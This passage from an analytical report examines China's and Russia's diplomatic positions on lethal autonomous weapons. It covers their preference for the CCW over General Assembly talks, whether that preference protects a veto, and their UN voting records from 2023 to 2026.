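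### How far to trust China's support

China's conduct at the conference is poorly documented. Løvold's account of the closed sessions does not mention China as either an opponent or a defender of the stronger drafts. China was not one of the five states that had voted against the October resolution calling for negotiations. This makes active obstruction less likely but does not show that China would have accepted a protocol.

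On a favourable reading, China has moved since 2018, when it wanted a ban only on using the weapons. By 2025 it supported a binding instrument, on a condition that the GGE could at least partly meet, and in 2026 it joined the consensus on a characterisation of the weapons. In den Bosch said every delegation felt it had made "challenging concessions" to reach that consensus. China has also asked fairly consistently for rules on military AI. The South China Morning Post reported that China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, called for them at the previous Review Conference, in 2021.

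On a sceptical reading, China gives up little by offering support while other states block agreement. It can present itself as the responsible military power without accepting any limit on its weapons. Kania called China's position "strategic ambiguity" in 2018, long before Russia and the United States argued over the wording of a mandate. In a 2021 speech that hints at the benefit to China, Li urged "great powers" to show restraint and opposed the use of AI to seek "absolute military superiority", which sounds like a criticism of the United States. Ebo and Prizeman's point about states that hide behind the one delegation breaking consensus also applies, since Russia's objections spared China from revealing its own.

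The sceptical reading fits the record somewhat better. Russia joined the September consensus too, without changing its position, so joining is weak evidence that China changed its own. An action with some downside for China, such as co-sponsoring the seven-state proposal or declaring that conditions were mature, would have been stronger evidence. China did not co-sponsor the proposal, and it did not declare conditions mature in its September statement.

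China's support may still be sincere, even if it requires little of China. A treaty that banned only weapons with all five of China's characteristics would hardly constrain the Chinese armed forces, and China may well want one. It would have much more reason to resist the broader treaty that most supporters have in mind. Because China insists on agreeing the scope first, it can support the narrow treaty and oppose the broad one without changing its stated position. The expert group's new mandate may force China to be clearer, because the group has to recommend by 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. If the group's draft covers weapons that China intends to use, China's response will be far more informative than anything it has said so far.

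## Where the talks should take place, and how the two states voted at the UN

China and Russia disagree about new law on autonomous weapons but largely agree about where to discuss them. Both want the talks held in the CCW and object to parallel talks under the UN General Assembly. Yet Russia votes against the Assembly's resolutions on the subject, while China abstained at least through 2025. Their explanations of vote suggest that objections to the forum account for less of their voting than either state implies.

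### The case for Geneva

Russia gave its reasons in November 2023, when the UN General Assembly's First Committee considered its first draft resolution on LAWS. According to the official record, *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate called the GGE "the only and best forum". A year later, Russia called the CCW "the only optimal one" in the statement published by its Foreign Ministry. Russia argues that all the key states developing these weapons take part in the GGE, and that the group balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It adds that the parties endorsed this view in the eleven guiding principles and at the 2021 Review Conference.

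Russia overstates the guiding principles, which describe the CCW as an appropriate framework but do not rule out others. Its argument about participation is stronger, and states with very different views on the weapons share it. In 2023 the United States called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" because diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and engineers all contribute there. Poland thought other forums often lacked technical and diplomatic capacity.

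The main argument for New York is that it includes more states. Indonesia welcomed the 2023 resolution partly because it would bring states outside the CCW into the discussion. Russia replies that the GGE already admits such states. They can attend and speak but have no part in the group's decisions.

In 2024 the Assembly decided to hold informal consultations in New York. Russia saw no "added value" in them and warned that they could undermine the GGE's efforts to bring positions closer together. The consultations took place in May 2025. Six months later, Russia complained that a limited number of states had merely repeated well-known positions, according to a machine-made transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). That criticism may be fair, but talks that changed nobody's position probably did not do the damage Russia had warned of. The GGE went on to adopt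 its final text by consensus in September 2026.

China calls the CCW the "most appropriate" forum, a slightly weaker claim than Russia's "only optimal". In 2023 its delegate argued that new discussions in the General Assembly would have "a negative impact on the existing process", without explaining how.

Russian and Chinese officials held consultations in Beijing in 2024. In its account of the talks, Russia stressed how close the two states' approaches to LAWS were, while China did not mention military AI in its own. Governments choose what to put in such accounts, so the omission does not mean that China disagreed. Russia had more reason to publicize having a partner, since only four other states had joined it in voting against the 2023 draft in committee.

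### Does the preference protect a veto?

Critics suspect that some states value the CCW mainly because they can block decisions there. Løvold notes that the parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003, and that deciding by consensus tends to produce weak outcomes or none. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

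In Russia's case the suspicion is well supported. In its 2023 statement, Russia asked for the work to continue on the basis of "the discussion mandate of the Group, the agreed agenda and the principle of consensus". It thus openly treats the consensus rule as one of the forum's merits, along with a mandate that does not extend to negotiation.

Russia's positions on other forums also suggest that it prefers those where it can block a decision. In November 2025 it opposed a proposal for informal exchanges on military AI, although these were to take place in Geneva. It suggested the UN Disarmament Commission instead, which meets in New York and works by consensus, so Russia can block a decision there as it can in the CCW. At a meeting in 2023 it opposed moving LAWS to the UN, but also criticised the Convention on Cluster Munitions because states had drafted that treaty "outside the framework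 of the United Nations". These positions are not strictly inconsistent, since the UN services the CCW and Russia may regard it as part of the UN system.

Russia denies that the choice of forum causes deadlock. In a debate on disarmament in general, its delegate blamed the lack of new agreements on Western states that were unwilling to engage in respectful and equal dialogue (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025). New Zealand, explaining its vote on the Conference on Disarmament, argued that strict consensus, "even for procedural matters", had kept that body from doing its job.

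The best reply to critics of the CCW is that a treaty written elsewhere would bind few of the states most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons if China, Russia and the United States stayed out. A CCW protocol that all three accepted could achieve more, even with weaker rules.

This reply depends on the powers being willing to negotiate in the CCW. At the November 2026 Review Conference, Russia would not agree to negotiate there either. The broadcaster CNA attributed the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States. As long as that opposition continues, the choice is between a treaty without the main military powers and no treaty. A treaty without them could still bind its members and put some pressure on other states, though how much is hard to predict.

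The suspicion is harder to test for China, which can leave the objecting to Russia.

### The votes

The same states vote in the First Committee and the full Assembly, but the totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes or change their vote. The counts below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | What members asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | Russia | China |
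|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Against | Abstained |
| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Against | Abstained |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the CCW's set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Against | Abstained |
| Draft L.37 (2026) | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163-5-9 | Not confirmed | Against (committee) | Not against (committee); abstention or vote in favour not confirmed |

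Løvold reports that five states voted against the 2026 draft in committee on 29 October: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Nine states abstained, but he does not name them, so it is unclear from his report whether China abstained, voted in favour or did not vote. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in December, so the 2026 count may not be final.

The UN library's catalogue entry for resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, probably by mistake. Sponsorship would be very odd, since China had abstained in committee and Russia had voted against. The entry gives the Assembly's vote of 1 December but takes the sponsors from the record of a different meeting. Neither state appears among the sponsors in the committee's own tally, the UN General Assembly's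 *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

China and Russia voted unusually consistently over these years. India voted against the 2023 draft in committee and for the 2025 one. The United States switched from voting for to voting against, and Israel from abstaining to voting against.

### What each state objected to

In 2023 the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the LAWS draft. Russia opposed four and abstained on the other seven.

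Two of the four paragraphs were in the preamble. Iran, which also disliked them, explained that one brought in human rights and the other referred to events from which some states had been left out. Of the remaining two, one invited organisations outside government to submit their views, and the other put LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Only the agenda item clearly concerned where the talks should take place. Russia only abstained on the request for a report by the Secretary-General, and later contributed a submission to it.

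China voted for one of the eleven paragraphs and abstained on the other ten. Its delegate said China abstained on the draft as a whole because of the forum and because the draft overlooked the word "lethal" and so confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems".

The word "lethal" matters because the broader term could cover systems that attack only equipment, or that disable people without killing them. Using the broader term would also move the discussion further from China's proposed ban, in which lethality is the first of the five characteristics. Russia made a similar complaint in 2024, warning that inconsistent use of the two terms could create legal uncertainty.

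The two states' objections were much alike up to this point, but they disagreed about legally binding rules. In 2023 Russia opposed "any international legally binding instrument" on these weapons, as well as a moratorium on developing and using them. At the same meeting, China supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right". This difference is the most likely reason Russia voted against and China abstained.

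A preference for the CCW cannot fully explain either state's vote. China correctly told the committee that many countries shared its view of the CCW. Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States all described it as the best or most appropriate place for the talks, and Australia and the United States also opposed any parallel process. But all five voted for the resolution. They evidently thought that a report by the Secretary-General could contribute to the GGE's work without replacing it. China may have voted differently because of its concern about the word "lethal", or for reasons it did not give.

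Russia had more objections to the 2024 resolution and voted against ten of its paragraphs, including the one that provided for the New York consultations. The forum argument applied best to this resolution, because members were creating a new place to talk.

### What an abstention can show

Under the Assembly's rules, abstentions do not count as votes cast, so abstaining does not help defeat a resolution. China has therefore not tried to vote down any of the three resolutions adopted from 2023 to 2025, and the majorities were too large for its vote to have defeated them.

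States also abstain for very different reasons. South Africa abstained on the paragraph requesting the Secretary-General's report because it expected high costs and thought the CCW's parties had already made their views clear, but it voted for the resolution as a whole. New Zealand abstained on the Conference on Disarmament resolution in 2025 because it was disappointed that the body had achieved so little. Readers would need an explanation of vote to know that it wanted faster progress.

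China's votes on other subjects help narrow down the possibilities. On 6 November 2025, the day China abstained on LAWS, the committee also voted on a resolution about military AI in general. In separate votes on its paragraphs, China supported at least twelve that Russia opposed or abstained on. Two of these, by Russia's account, asserted that human rights law applies to military AI, and another concerned the participation of non-governmental organisations.

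So China does not seem to mind the Assembly discussing military AI, or to share all of Russia's dislike of human rights language and campaigners. Its reservations appear to be specific to autonomous weapons. This fits its argument that LAWS already have a forum in the CCW, but it also fits a simpler wish to avoid new restrictions, because the LAWS resolutions are meant to lead to rules on particular weapons and a general resolution on military AI brings no ban any closer.

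A vote in favour would not prove much either. In 2023 China voted for the resolutions supporting the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though it has joined neither treaty. Russia cast the only vote against each resolution. China is evidently willing to endorse a treaty in the Assembly without accepting its obligations. Its repeated refusal to endorse the much milder LAWS texts is therefore more significant than an abstention usually is.

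### When the texts supported the CCW

In 2023 and 2024 Russia could complain that the resolutions' sponsors wanted to move the talks to New York. But in the 2025 resolution members asked the CCW's parties to finish their own work, and in the 2026 resolution they asked the CCW to begin negotiations. If Russia had mainly wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, it should have found these requests easier to accept.

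Russia voted against both drafts. In 2025 it opposed five of the eleven paragraphs put to separate votes and abstained on the other six. The United States also opposed three of those five. In 2023 it had voted for the whole resolution, although it shared Russia's preference for holding talks in the CCW. The committee's tally identifies the paragraphs only by number, so it does not show whether any of them still dealt with holding talks in New York.

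Russia could argue on procedural grounds that the General Assembly, many of whose members are outside the CCW, should not tell the Convention's parties what to do next. In 2024 it had already objected to deadlines and to "the prejudgment of the results" of the talks. That is a reasonable point about institutions, but the result Russia did not want prejudged was whether the talks would lead to a treaty. It then resisted the same step at the Review Conference, where the CCW's own parties were deciding and nobody was proposing to move the talks. Russia's opposition to new law explains all of these votes. Its argument about the forum explains the 2024 vote well, the 2023 vote in part, and the later votes hardly at all.

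China's abstention in 2025 is also hard to explain by the first concern it raised in 2023. The request to complete the set of elements went at least some way towards meeting that concern, yet China abstained on all eleven paragraphs, after supporting one two years earlier. China's insistence that states agree on definitions and scope before they negotiate explains the abstention better, because the 2025 text referred to future negotiations.

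It would therefore be useful to know how China voted on the 2026 draft. By then the GGE had agreed on a characterisation of the weapons, which was part of what China had asked for. Another abstention would suggest that China still did not consider conditions mature. A vote in favour would be its first for one of these resolutions and would put it on record as supporting negotiations in the CCW. It would not commit China to a treaty, however, because the draft called only for "an instrument".
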